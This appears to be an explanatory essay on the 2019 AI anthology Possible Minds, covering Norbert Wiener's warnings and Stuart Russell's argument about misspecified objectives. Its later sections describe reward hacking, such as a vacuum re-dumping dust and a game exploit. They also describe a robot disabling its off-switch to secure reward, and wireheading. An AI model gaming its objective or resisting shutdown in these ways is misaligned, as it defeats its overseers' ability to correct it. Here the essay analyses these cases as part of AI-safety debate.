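# Possible Minds (2019): Twenty-Five Essays on the Future of Artificial Intelligence

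## What the book is and who wrote it

*Possible Minds*, subtitled *Twenty-Five Ways of Looking at AI*, is a collection of essays on artificial intelligence (AI). The literary agent John Brockman edited it, and Penguin Press published it on 19 February 2019. Its twenty-five authors are mostly scientists writing for general readers, and they disagree about how capable and how dangerous machines will become. Brockman started from *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of what automatic machines might do to society.

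Most of the essays run from seven to fifteen pages, though the last, by the scientist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram, is about nineteen. Brockman introduces each author before the essay, often with an anecdote. The first essay is by Seth Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on quantum computers. In *Deep Thinking*, a 2018 draft of the book that the US House Oversight Committee released in 2025, Brockman introduces Lloyd by recalling a visit to Aspen in 1988, two weeks before Lloyd's teacher Heinz Pagels died in a hiking accident. He then gives Lloyd's view of the excitement over AI, that robots "still can't tie their own shoes."

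Going by the short biographies on Brockman's web page for *Possible Minds* (2019), the authors sort by trade roughly like this:

| Field | Authors |
|---|---|
| Computing, robotics and the technology business | Judea Pearl, Stuart Russell, Rodney Brooks, Jaan Tallinn, Anca Dragan, Chris Anderson, W. Daniel Hillis, Alex Pentland, Stephen Wolfram |
| Physics | Seth Lloyd, Frank Wilczek, Max Tegmark, David Deutsch, Neil Gershenfeld |
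| Psychology and cognitive science | Steven Pinker, Tom Griffiths, Alison Gopnik |
| History of science | George Dyson, David Kaiser, Peter Galison |
| Biology | Venki Ramakrishnan, George Church |
| Art history and curating | Hans Ulrich Obrist, Caroline Jones |
| Philosophy | Daniel Dennett |

### Brockman and Edge

Brockman was born in 1941 and grew up in Boston, where his father sold flowers wholesale. In *Possible Minds* (2019), a review and interview in *A Plus*, a magazine for Hong Kong accountants, he said that he took a business degree at Columbia and then went to work among New York's avant-garde artists. By his own account, he became a literary agent more or less by accident. In 1973 the organisers of a conference at Big Sur, California, invited him at the last minute, and when he arrived he learned that he was replacing the physicist Richard Feynman as keynote speaker. Several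 of the people there had written bestsellers, and none had an agent. Brockman sold books for two of them, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson and the neuroscientist John Lilly, for enough money to persuade him to continue. His later clients included Richard Dawkins and Jared Diamond.

The agency put Brockman at the centre of a circle of scientists who wrote for the public. In 1981 he founded the Reality Club, whose members discussed problems outside their own specialities, at first in the board room of the New York Academy of Sciences. In 1996 he moved the idea online as Edge.org, which published talks, essays and an annual question for its contributors. Edge also ran dinners and small conferences. On its page for a 2015 dinner, it describes its method as finding sophisticated minds and then to "put them in a room together". Brockman calls scientists who explain their work to the public themselves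 "the third culture", a term the Long Now Foundation repeats on its page for his 2019 *Possible Minds* seminar. Several of the book's contributors, including Russell, Pearl, Brooks and Hillis, had worked with him long before it.

### How the book came about

Brockman had followed AI since the 1960s but lost interest in the 1980s, when Japan's government was paying for the Fifth Generation project, a large national effort to build a new kind of computer for AI. American researchers took the project very seriously, but it failed. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go from the London company DeepMind, revived his interest. In January 2016 he gave a dinner in New York for DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, which he reported the next month in *Demis Hassibis* (2016), an email whose subject line misspells the name. The following April he gave another at the Quality Chop House in London. Brockman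 recalled in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (2019) that the plan was for Hassabis to talk with David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who had helped found the theory of quantum computing. Most of the other guests, including the novelist Ian McEwan, the musician Brian Eno and the film director Terry Gilliam, had nothing to do with computers.

That same spring Brockman read *The Human Use of Human Beings* for the first time. In September 2016 he brought a group of scientists and historians to a hotel in Washington, Connecticut. Neil Gershenfeld, who directs MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms, remarked there on how well Wiener's worries had lasted and said, "We should do him a favor and rewrite his book." Lloyd agreed. More dinners followed in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in London, and Brockman began to commission essays.

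He gave the authors a loose brief and let them choose whether to mention Wiener. He asked them to think about Wallace Stevens's poem "Thirteen Ways of Looking at a Blackbird", which presumably gave the book its subtitle, and about the parable of the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. He wrote that AI was too big for any one perspective. Because nobody had to answer a common question or reply to anyone else, two essays can seem to contradict each other when their authors are discussing different things. Hassabis, whose work had prompted the project, did not contribute an essay.

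The book's working title was *Deep Thinking*. The draft under that name must have been written after Stephen Hawking's death in March 2018, because Brockman refers in it to "the late Stephen Hawking". It already has the final subtitle and publication date. The title had changed by 16 October 2018, when Brockman passed on the first review of *Possible Minds*, from the trade magazine *Publishers Weekly*, in an email headed *Enlightening, entertaining, and exciting* (2018). He gives no reason for the change in these accounts.

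### The date of the conference

Fifteen speakers also met in Morris, Connecticut, for what Edge calls the Possible Minds Conference, but Edge gives conflicting dates for the meeting. Its list of master classes, seminars and events gives 8 and 9 September 2018 and names the speakers for each day. But when Edge released the complete recordings at Thanksgiving 2019, in *The Possible Minds Conference*, its editor described them as an update "following on from the publication" of the book, which came out in February 2019. A listing under Edge's *Special Events* gives the date as 15 April 2019.

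The 2018 date for the conference is correct. On Sunday 9 September 2018, Brockman looked back on the weekend in an email, *the meeting* (2018), to Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender who regularly backed Edge, and pasted in the speakers' summaries of their talks. In December, his *Invitation* (2018) to the book's launch party placed the conference "after completion of Possible Minds". The conference therefore took place after the book was written and five months before it was published. Edge also correctly used the word "completion" in an August 2019 note that a blogger copied in *George Dyson Talks AI in the Wild* (2019). Edge released the talks after the book was published. The first talk in its 2019 index after publication is dated 16 April, so the April date on the listing is probably a posting date. Lloyd's talk went up only on 28 October, according to Edge's *Special Events*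 archive.

The talks date from the same year as the essays, and eleven of the fifteen speakers also wrote for the book. The talks are therefore not evidence of how the essayists reconsidered their views after readers had responded to it.

### Five terms

Deep learning is the method behind AlphaGo and behind most of the progress that the authors had in mind. It means training many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. Each unit in a network multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. At the start the weights are random and the output is useless. In the commonest kind of training, a computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and then changes every weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error:

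new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error for that weight)

After enough repetitions, the network can become very good at its task. Nobody has written down the rules it follows, and recovering them from millions of weights is hard.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can do. AlphaGo was not an AGI, since it could only play Go. A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than people across nearly all tasks that matter. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the standard argument for how AGI might lead to superintelligence when he debated Dennett in Brooklyn in March 2019, with Brockman moderating. Suppose people build a machine that is as good as they are at designing AI. Machines improve, so within a year or two one is better at it than people are. That machine can design something better than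 people could have designed, and so better than itself. Its successor can do the same. Chalmers credited the idea to the statistician I. J. Good and thought it could end in systems as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. The argument's weak point is the size of the steps. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the process may slow down or stall, and Chalmers gave no argument that it wouldn't.

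An existential risk is a danger that could kill all humans or permanently ruin humanity's future. A disaster with survivors can also count if they could never recover what they had lost.

Value alignment means making a machine's objective match what people want. This is difficult, partly because what people do is an imperfect guide to what they want. Tom Griffiths, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, gave an example at the 2018 conference. A superintelligent machine that tried to infer human wishes from human behaviour would observe that people have not cured cancer. It might conclude that they do not care about cancer, when they are just not clever enough to cure it. Griffiths argued that the machine would need a good model of people's limitations to infer their wishes correctly.

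### AI as it stood in 2018

The authors were writing about the AI of 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Programs had learned Go and chess by playing against themselves, and played both better than any person. Deep-learning systems were starting to recognise images and speech better than people did. A Tesla could follow a route and change lanes on a freeway but could not drive itself through city streets, and one of Uber's self-driving cars had struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona that year. Dennett called the human surface of voice assistants such as Apple's Siri "paper-thin". Griffiths pointed out that AI's successes had depended on ever larger data sets and ever more computing power, whereas people often learn from a few examples. Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, thought the human ability to innovate creatively was far beyond AI's reach. Even Chalmers, who was sure that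 superintelligence was possible, told the Brooklyn audience that no AI yet came near general human intelligence and that none would within twenty years.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was invited to the conference but was too ill to attend, sent a statement objecting to claims about what AI "cannot do". Edge later published it with the talks. Kahneman was puzzled to hear so many of these claims when the new AI was less than ten years old, and he called them "dated almost before they are uttered". He recalled that his teacher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had said in the 1950s that computers would "never" understand language, and had immediately explained that by "never" he meant at least fifty years. He also reminded the debunkers that two brilliant people had once helped to bring on an "AI winter", a collapse of interest in the field, by proving what a one-layer neural network could not do.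 The proof was correct, but it did not apply to networks with many layers, which later succeeded. Several of the essays raise the same question of whether the limits they describe apply to machines in general or only to those of 2018.

### The division the publisher advertised

Penguin promoted the book by highlighting its contributors' disagreements. In its description of the 2020 paperback edition of Brockman's *Possible Minds*, using wording already in the 2018 draft, Penguin wrote that the Berkeley computer scientist Russell, the MIT physicist Tegmark and Tallinn, a programmer who helped develop Skype, are "deeply concerned with the threat of AI, including the existential one", while the roboticist Brooks, Dennett and the Harvard psychologist Pinker "have a very different view".

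The first three all fear that a superintelligent machine could escape human control. The other three have less in common. Pinker denies that intelligence brings a desire for power. Dennett would rather people built tools than conscious machines, and he told the Brooklyn audience that people might grow dangerously dependent on much less clever systems long before superintelligence arrived. Brooks is concerned with machines that already exist, and thinks the present situation may be "much more pernicious" than anything Wiener feared.

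## Why Brockman built the book around Norbert Wiener

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematics professor at MIT, feared that some people would use automatic machines to control everybody else, and that a machine able to learn would pursue a purpose its makers had not intended. Brockman treated these fears as one in his introduction to *Possible Minds*, but the contributors who cite Wiener tend to discuss only one of them.

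### Cybernetics and the anti-aircraft gun

Wiener made his name in pure mathematics. According to *Norbert Wiener*, an essay in The New York Review of Books, he gave mathematicians their first rigorous way to describe the collective behaviour of wiggly curves. In September 1940, while German aircraft were bombing Britain, he wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, to offer his help. He spent the next few years working on an "anti-aircraft predictor", as Najafi recounts in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, an interview with Peter Galison.

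A gunner cannot aim at an aircraft where he sees it, because it moves while the shell is in the air. Take an aircraft flying at 100 metres per second and a shell that needs 10 seconds to reach it. The gun has to point 1,000 metres ahead:

aiming point = present position + (speed × flight time of the shell)

This works only if the pilot holds his course, and a pilot under fire swerves. Wiener therefore extrapolated statistically from the aircraft's recent path. As Lloyd points out in Brockman's collection, Wiener noticed that the path reflects the pilot's quirks and habits, so a machine predicting the aircraft is to some extent predicting a person.

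Feedback means using the results of an action to correct the next one, as a thermostat does. Suppose a gunner's first shell bursts 200 metres behind an aircraft that is flying steadily, and he corrects his aim by half the miss each time. The next shells miss by 100 metres, then 50, then 25. If he instead corrects by two and a half times the miss, the second shell bursts 300 metres in front, the third 450 metres behind and the fourth 675 metres in front. He has the same information in both cases, but engineers call the second feedback loop unstable because the correction is so strong that each miss is larger than the last.

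Wiener thought that bodies work the same way. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand because he gets no signals from his muscles and tendons about his position. Cybernetics, from the Greek for "helmsman", was Wiener's science of control and communication in animals and machines, and in 1948 he published a technical book under that name. Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, traces Wiener's ethical writing to the same wartime work, which led him to see early what feedback systems might do to society once engineers joined them to digital computers.

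### The Human Use of Human Beings

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) presented these ideas to general readers without the difficult mathematics. His argument rests on the second law of thermodynamics, by which an isolated system drifts towards disorder. Living things and well-run societies resist this drift for a while by taking in information and adjusting to it. By this reasoning, an organisation that sends orders down but lets no information back up has cut its own feedback loop. It also treats its members as parts of a machine. Wiener called the 1950 edition a protest against "this inhuman use of human beings".

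The edition most people have read is the milder one of 1954. Steve Heims, a physicist turned historian, compared the two editions in his introduction to a 1989 reissue. He found that Wiener organised the 1954 version around the physicist Willard Gibbs's idea that science deals in probabilities rather than certainties. That version omits much of the politics, as well as passages on running out of oil, copper and tin, and on carcinogens in synthetic food. The largest cut was the closing chapter, "Voices of Rigidity", in which Wiener compared the Catholic Church with the Communist Party and accused the United States of copying the methods of both without the faith of either. He also called the FBI a worthy counterpart of the Soviet secret police.

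Brockman writes that Wiener softened the book "under pressure from his peers". Heims suggests instead that a publisher might well have preferred a less political book in 1954, when the government was holding its security hearings against the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. In Heims's account, Wiener was busy with a lecture tour of India and his autobiography and took little interest in the revision, though he must have agreed to it. Neither Brockman nor Heims cites a document that would settle the matter. Brockman also calls the first edition "lost to us", which is too strong, since Heims reprinted its final pages in 1989.

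### The first warning: people controlling people

Wiener stated his first fear most clearly in response to Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar. Reviewing *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948, Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would gather data on production, markets and opinion to work out what was most likely to happen next. A state that owned one would be the best-informed player in every game and could beat everyone else.

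Wiener quoted the review at length and then said the machine was far too crude to seize control by itself. He feared that a group of people would use it "to increase their control over the rest of the human race", or that leaders would govern by methods as narrow as if a machine had devised them. He believed this had already begun, because strategists on both sides of the Cold War were applying game theory to policy.

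Wiener thought that people's variety protected them for the time being, because a machine could dominate only a society in which "the statistical differences among individuals are nil". In Brockman's collection, David Kaiser, an MIT historian of science, explains why this protection failed. The companies that choose people's advertisements and news make their money from the small differences between people, and they have enough data to treat each person separately, so they don't need everyone to be alike.

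### The second warning: the wrong purpose

The other fear, nearly as old, appears in "The Machine Age", an essay that Wiener drafted in 1949 and never published. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes its warning that machines would do what people asked, not what they ought to have asked. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener described different dangers depending on whether a machine can learn. A machine that cannot learn follows instructions literally, like the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", which grants a father's wish for money through compensation for his son's death in a factory. A machine that learns is like the genie in the bottle. It acts on what it has learned, and its decisions need not match those its owner would have made.

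Wiener also explained how a learning machine might stop doing the task it was designed for. A designer can build in a feature as a constraint, which learning cannot change, or as a preference, which it can. If the rules of chess are built into a chess program only as preferences, learning may turn it without notice into a program that does something else entirely.

Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a four-page article in *Science*, turned these remarks into an argument. He began by disputing the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in. His example was an IBM program for checkers (draughts) that rated each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and freedom to move. From time to time it stopped playing, reviewed its past games, and looked for weights that fitted the wins better than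 the losses. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer, who had lost an effective understanding of many of the steps by which it chose its moves.

Machines also act so fast that people who could in principle understand and correct everything a machine does may still be too late. Wiener's examples were a factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles he can't sell, and a machine put in charge of nuclear war. Programmers couldn't train the war machine on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use war games. If the scoring of the games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and destroy the country. Wiener concluded that anyone who cannot interfere once the machine has started had "better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one he really wants.

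The conclusion applies only to machines that act too fast, or too irrevocably, for anyone to step in. The bottle factory is a poor example, because its owner had six months to check his stock and stop production. Wiener uses slavery to explain the difficulty with the obvious remedy, closer supervision. A master wants his slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but cannot have both completely. A clever Greek slave must often have managed his less clever Roman owner. By analogy, a machine gets harder to supervise as it gets more useful. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, points out how closely Wiener's article matches what people there later wrote about AI risk. Russell took the title of his essay, "The Purpose Put into the Machine", from Wiener's article.

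### Where the famous lines come from

Writers on Wiener, including several in *Possible Minds*, move freely between his works. The lines they quote most come from four different works:

| Wiener's words | Source |
|---|---|
| "irresponsible militarists" | Letter in *The Atlantic Monthly*, January 1947 |
| "We must cease to kiss the whip that lashes us" | *The Human Use of Human Beings*, 1950 edition |
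| "the choice of good and evil knocks at our door" | *The Human Use of Human Beings*, still there in 1954, without the whip |
| "the purpose put into the machine" | *Science*, May 1960 |
| "a comfortable hammock" | *God & Golem, Inc.*, 1964 |

Brockman and The Marginalian (2019) both give the right source for the hammock line, in which Wiener denied that robot slaves would wait on an idle humanity. Kaiser seems to have worked from the 1954 edition, because he quotes a complaint about Senator Joseph McCarthy, who became famous only after Wiener finished the first edition in autumn 1949.

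Penguin, the publisher, was less careful in its advertising for *Possible Minds*, which quotes the knock at the door and says that Wiener's book "ended" with it. The 1950 edition actually ended with the attack on rigid institutions, and the 1954 edition with a chapter on language and jamming. Penguin also joins two of Wiener's sentences with an ellipsis, leaving out what he wrote about organisations. He was describing machines made of people, the "bureaus and vast laboratories and armies and corporations", and he said that the genie of a corporation was just as fearsome as one in a story. Without those words, the passage looks like a prophecy about AI. The essay by the computer designer Daniel Hillis, which treats corporations and nation states as the first machine intelligences, is probably the closest to the passage's original meaning.

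### Brockman's route to Wiener

Brockman came to Wiener through the composer John Cage, who invited him and a few other young people in the New York arts to a series of dinners about media and communication. At one dinner Cage gave him a copy of Wiener's *Cybernetics*. Brockman dates the invitation to 1966 in the draft of his introduction, but to 1965 in *The Overdue Debate* (Brockman, 2019). In 1967 he and Stewart Brand, who was preparing the first *Whole Earth Catalog*, spent two days reading and annotating the same copy. The next year Brockman became a consultant, helping clients rethink their work in the light of cybernetics. His Edge biography, *John Brockman*, lists General Electric, the White House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff among them. Wiener would presumably have disapproved of these clients, since he refused to do any more military work after 1945.

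All this time, a first edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* sat on Brockman's shelf next to *Cybernetics*. When he finally opened it in 2016, he was shocked at how much of the present Wiener had foreseen. He had known the exciting side of cybernetics for fifty years but discovered its angry side late, and in its angriest version, which may explain the tone of his introduction. Using quotations supplied by the historian George Dyson, Brockman dwells on Wiener's contempt for financiers, propagandists and the heads of great laboratories, whom Wiener compared to bishops. He says that the founders of today's dominant companies now hold the whip. A few lines later he asks whether humanity will be able to control a self-improving AI, treating Wiener's warnings as if they applied equally to both cases.

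### Why people stopped talking about Wiener

Brockman gives several reasons why Wiener dropped out of discussion. He says colleagues such as John von Neumann and Claude Shannon wanted to commercialise the new technologies, and Wiener's book conflicted with that goal. The computer scientist John McCarthy disliked Wiener, refused to use the word "cybernetics" and coined "artificial intelligence" instead. Pearl told Brockman that Wiener's metaphors came from analogue circuits and became outdated once people wanted to talk about programs, codes and memory. By 1970 nobody was discussing Wiener, though his ideas had spread so widely that people no longer needed a name for them.

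Heims agrees that cybernetics spread widely, and finds its concepts in cell biology, medicine, anthropology, psychiatry, ecology and economics. He stresses weapons rather than commerce in Wiener's quarrel with his colleagues. In 1947 Wiener publicly refused to send a wartime paper to a researcher at an aircraft company who was working on guided missiles. Wiener also avoided government and corporate money that might compromise him, and resigned from the National Academy of Sciences. Heims writes that most of Wiener's scientific colleagues were offended or embarrassed and took him seriously only as a mathematician. Links' *The socialism of Norbert Wiener*, from a socialist journal, goes further and blames Wiener's disappearance from public debate after 1964 largely on his call to reject military funding.

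The dates do not fit that last claim very well. Wiener's refusal was public from 1947, but Lloyd says cybernetics stayed in fashion until the early 1960s, and Brockman's artist friends were still reading it in the mid-1960s. Military money explains why scientists avoided Wiener during his lifetime, but Pearl's explanation better accounts for why the next generation never took up his work. Brockman's further claim that Wiener's vision lacked "the cognitive element" is harder to accept as it stands, because Heims traces cognitive science, the study of the mind as an information processor, partly to the post-war discussions of cybernetics in which Wiener took part.

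### Lloyd's verdict

Slate published a version of Lloyd's essay under the title *Norbert Wiener’s Human Use of Human Beings is more relevant than ever* (2019). In the extract Brockman posted on Edge, Lloyd calls Wiener's book both "remarkably prescient" and "remarkably wrong".

Lloyd thinks Wiener was right that information is the key to complex systems, and that organisms, brains and societies consist of interlocking feedback loops. Engineers later built the Saturn V moon rocket using methods that Wiener and others had developed for missiles. Wiener brought Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts to MIT, where they worked on the artificial neurons from which deep learning descends. He also foresaw that automation would raise output and put people out of work.

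Lloyd thinks Wiener went wrong when he extended cybernetics to human beings. Cybernetics produced satellites and telephone exchanges but very little of use for organising society. Wiener expected the price of a computer to fall from hundreds of thousands of dollars to tens of thousands, and he did not foresee what transistors and integrated circuits would do. Because he thought so much about control, he did not imagine bottom-up innovation. Artificial limbs that exchange signals with their wearer's nerves, which he thought imminent in 1950, were still in their very early stages seventy years later.

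The point about artificial limbs is fair, and Wiener's work shows why he was hopeful. He and his MIT colleagues were building a glove to let deaf people feel speech. It split sound into, for example, five frequency bands and sent each to a different finger as a vibration. A run of 80 trials with a learned vocabulary of twelve words produced only six errors. But the glove used a working sense, while a limb that exchanges signals with the nerves has no such channel, and that turned out to be the hard part.

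Lloyd is less fair about chess. He cites an appendix to the 1948 *Cybernetics* in which Wiener expected programs to look two or three moves ahead, and suggests that a computer champion within fifty years might have surprised Wiener. But by 1954 Wiener accepted Shannon's conjecture that a program might reach master strength, and in 1960 he reported that friends in the field expected this within 10 to 25 years. Lloyd also says that Wiener foresaw people handing society over to an AI that would wreak havoc. That blurs the two warnings, since Wiener expressly said that the danger of the governing machine was not that it might take control by itself. Finally, Lloyd treats Wiener's failed predictions as a reason to doubt runaway progress in AI, although Wiener's worst error was to underestimate computers.

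### Kaiser and Gershenfeld on what Wiener missed

Kaiser's essay is about a single word. In 1948 Shannon, then at Bell Labs, defined information so that engineers could measure it without asking what a message meant. When all the possible messages are equally likely, the formula is:

information in bits = log₂ (number of possible messages)

A choice among eight messages carries three bits. Four letters picked at random from the alphabet carry about 18.8 bits, whether they spell LOVE or QXZJ. The formula has the same form as the one for entropy, physicists' measure of disorder.

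Wiener drew political conclusions from the likeness between information and entropy. He argued that because entropy is not conserved, information is not either, so governments cannot stockpile it by stamping it secret, and it makes no sense as a commodity. Kaiser objects that elsewhere in the book Wiener uses "information" in a quite different sense, to mean a message worth hearing, which must add something new to what the community already knows. Wiener thought that Shakespeare bores schoolboys because the lines have become clichés. Kaiser finds this sense of information closer to the Victorian critic Matthew Arnold than to Shannon. He also notes that Google and Facebook have since grown rich by collecting clicks and "likes", which are information in Shannon's sense.

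The companies' profits do refute Wiener, but his argument was already weak without them, because goods that are not conserved, such as milk, can still be sold. Kaiser's charge that Wiener had not fully understood Shannon's idea is more doubtful. When messages are not equally likely, Shannon's measure of each one depends on how surprising it is, so a line that the listener can finish carries almost no bits. The example of the bored schoolboys fits that quite well. In his work on the glove, Wiener also distinguished a signal's capacity from its meaning and estimated how much of the signal he could discard. He knew both senses of "information" and switched between them when it suited his politics.

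Kaiser ends by wondering what deep learning might become if it were based on information as Wiener understood it. Language models unexpectedly provided part of the answer. Programmers train them to predict the next piece of a text and score them with Shannon's measure of surprise, which takes no account of meaning, yet the models learned to write meaningful prose.

Gershenfeld is the harshest of the three. He told the 2016 meeting in Connecticut, to general laughter, that he hated Wiener's book. He complains that Wiener mentions Shannon for chess and von Neumann for game theory but overlooks the work that made them important. Shannon had shown that if the noise on a line stays below a threshold, each equal addition of equipment cuts the chance of error by the same factor, for example from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001. In 1952 von Neumann presented a similar result for computers built from unreliable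 parts. This scaling made possible the huge networks and cheap computing on which deep learning depends. Von Neumann's result came too late for the 1950 edition of Wiener's book, but Wiener could have added it to the 1954 revision.

### What the frame gave the book and what it hid

Brand told Brockman that going back to pioneers gives a discussion a longer perspective, and Wiener did that for *Possible Minds*. As a founder of the field, he could not be dismissed as ignorant of it, and he had written about both dangers before there was an AI industry to defend or attack. He also set an example by criticising corporations and the military and refusing their money, which hurt his career. The downes.ca review *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue* calls it silly to look to Wiener for a plan against companies he could not have imagined, but credits him with the moral leadership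 that Brooks asks for.

Wiener unifies the essays less than Brockman's introduction suggests. Brockman let the contributors decide whether to mention him, and those who do use him in different ways. Russell uses Wiener's 1960 article. Pinker, who calls *The Human Use of Human Beings* the "touchstone for this volume", draws on Wiener's defence of open societies. Griffiths and the art historian Caroline Jones play on the book's title in their own essay titles. The focus on Wiener also favours feedback and control over the digital scaling that Gershenfeld describes, so it does little to explain why AI suddenly began to work in the 2010s.

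Brockman's frame also obscures a conflict between Wiener's two warnings. A machine that did exactly what its owner wanted would remove the danger he described in 1960, but if a government or company used it to control people, it would be the machine he feared in 1950.

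## Stuart Russell: machines that pursue the wrong objective

Stuart Russell's essay, "The Purpose Put into the Machine", is about the second of Wiener's warnings. Russell briefly mentions that elites might use machines to control everybody else, then turns to the problem of a capable machine with a badly chosen objective, which he considers the source of the existential risk from superintelligence. At a seminar that Long Now held for the book in February 2019, he said that the purpose in the machine has to be the one people desire, "otherwise we're toast."

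Russell is criticising a field he did much to define. He and Peter Norvig wrote its standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which presents the idea of intelligence he objects to.

### The argument

Russell starts from how AI researchers think of an intelligent machine, as an agent that perceives its surroundings and acts to maximize its expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The machine's designers decide what counts as valuable, for example by giving it a reward function, the rule that scores outcomes for the machine to maximize. A self-driving car takes its destination from the passenger, and it avoids pedestrians because programmers wrote that into its steering algorithm. Russell writes that no such car "knows" that pedestrians prefer not to be run over. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls this arrangement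 the "standard model" and points out that economists, statisticians and control theorists work in the same way.

People cannot state their objectives completely. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food and drink turned to gold too. Designers make the same mistake in small tasks. In the textbook, a vacuum cleaner that earns reward for sucking up dust learns to dump the dust out and suck it up again. In her essay for the book, the Berkeley roboticist Anca Dragan describes a program that found a loophole in a racing game and piled up points without winning the race. These two examples show that objectives go wrong easily, but not that the results are dangerous, because someone noticed the errors and could correct them.

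The danger is that an optimizer may use up things its objective leaves out. Russell imagines a machine told to make the oceans less acidic, which uses up the oxygen in the atmosphere as a side effect. Suppose it has 100 units of oxygen to draw on, and each unit it uses lowers the acidity by the same small amount. If the objective mentions only acidity, the best plan uses all 100 units. Using 99 would score slightly worse, because the objective gives no value to the unit left over. A less capable optimizer might stop at 60, so the harm grows with the machine's competence. This applies only to things that help the machine reach its goal, since it has no reason to use anything else.

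People could still step in, unless the machine prevented them. Here Russell relies on the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that staying in existence is an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues only because it helps with another goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Russell's version, that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot gets 1 point for delivering coffee and there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. It can expect 0.95 points if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first. Even without a survival instinct or a fear of death, the robot will disable the switch unless doing so loses it more than 0.05 points.

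The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts that staying on helps with many goals but denies that this means a machine will resist shutdown. A machine may have several goals, and some may favor letting people switch it off. If the coffee robot also lost 0.1 points for going against someone's wishes, it would leave the switch alone. To support a claim about existential risk, the argument must also show that machines would resist shutdown when their actions are about to cause a catastrophe, even though a catastrophe would defeat many goals. Showing that machines sometimes disobey is not enough, since Thorstad's dog also sometimes disobeys but will not eat its owner.

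Thorstad is right that the conclusion needs more than Omohundro's premise. Russell can supply part of what is missing. If people cannot write down everything they care about, they cannot be sure they have given the machine the right goals to counterbalance its others. But that answer works best for a machine whose designers write its objective by hand, and less clearly for one that learns its goals from a vast record of human behaviour, as later systems did.

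### Replies to the sceptics

Russell considers the usual objections and says that none of them "hold water". The most common is that people can just switch the machine off. He replies that a superintelligent machine would have thought of that. He compares relying on the switch to saying that there is no risk of losing to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because you only have to make the right moves. His reply works for a superintelligent machine but for few machines below that level, because a machine that can't outplan its operators can't stop them from switching it off.

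Others say that human-level AI is impossible. Russell finds this odd coming from AI researchers, who have spent decades defending the opposite view against philosophers. He compares them to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and promises the passengers that the petrol will run out first. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This anecdote doesn't show that superintelligence is possible, but it is a good reason to distrust confident denials. Russell added in 2022 that it is hard to imagine what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

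Russell tells people who think it is too soon to worry about AI that the right time depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. Nobody, he argues, would ignore an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2067. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell thinks a closer comparison is a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there, because companies and governments are already spending heavily on more capable AI. His reply is sound, but he does not mention a drawback of early work, which is that it may suit a kind of machine that nobody ends up building, as partly happened with his own proposal.

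The writer Kevin Kelly objected that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell agrees that there are many dimensions and that it is pointless to compare the IQs of Google's search engine, which cannot play chess, and Deep Blue, which cannot answer a search query. But he argues that, by Kelly's reasoning, "smarter than gorillas" would also mean nothing, and gorillas would have nothing to fear from humans. This is probably his best reply, because a machine can be dangerous without surpassing humans in every ability, as long as it surpasses them in those that decide who controls what. Russell also rejects the idea that a machine clever enough to cause trouble would understand what people had meant, which is the main point of his dispute with Steven Pinker.

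### Harriet, Robby and the paper clips

Russell doubts that anyone will ever write down human purposes correctly, so he looks for an approach that doesn't require it. He wants a formal problem, which he calls F, that would leave people happy with the result no matter how well a machine solved it. It is easy to choose a bad F. Suppose a person scores the machine's behaviour from time to time, and F is to maximise the total score. The perfect solution is to take control of the person and force them to give top marks, which researchers call wireheading.

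Russell suggests that machines maximize people's preferences about their future lives, starting out uncertain what those preferences are and treating every choice people have ever made as evidence. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which Russell wrote with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, gives a precise version of this proposal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour the rewards that would explain it. On its own, it has two faults. First, a robot that watches a woman make coffee could start to want coffee itself, when it should only learn that she likes it. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she doesn't stop to show where she keeps the spare supplies.

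Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game in which a machine must serve a person's preferences without knowing them and learns them from what the person does. Both players get the same payoff, so the person has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to learn. In Russell's example, Harriet collects paper clips and staples. If she has p paper clips and s staples, then

value to Harriet = θp + (1 − θ)s

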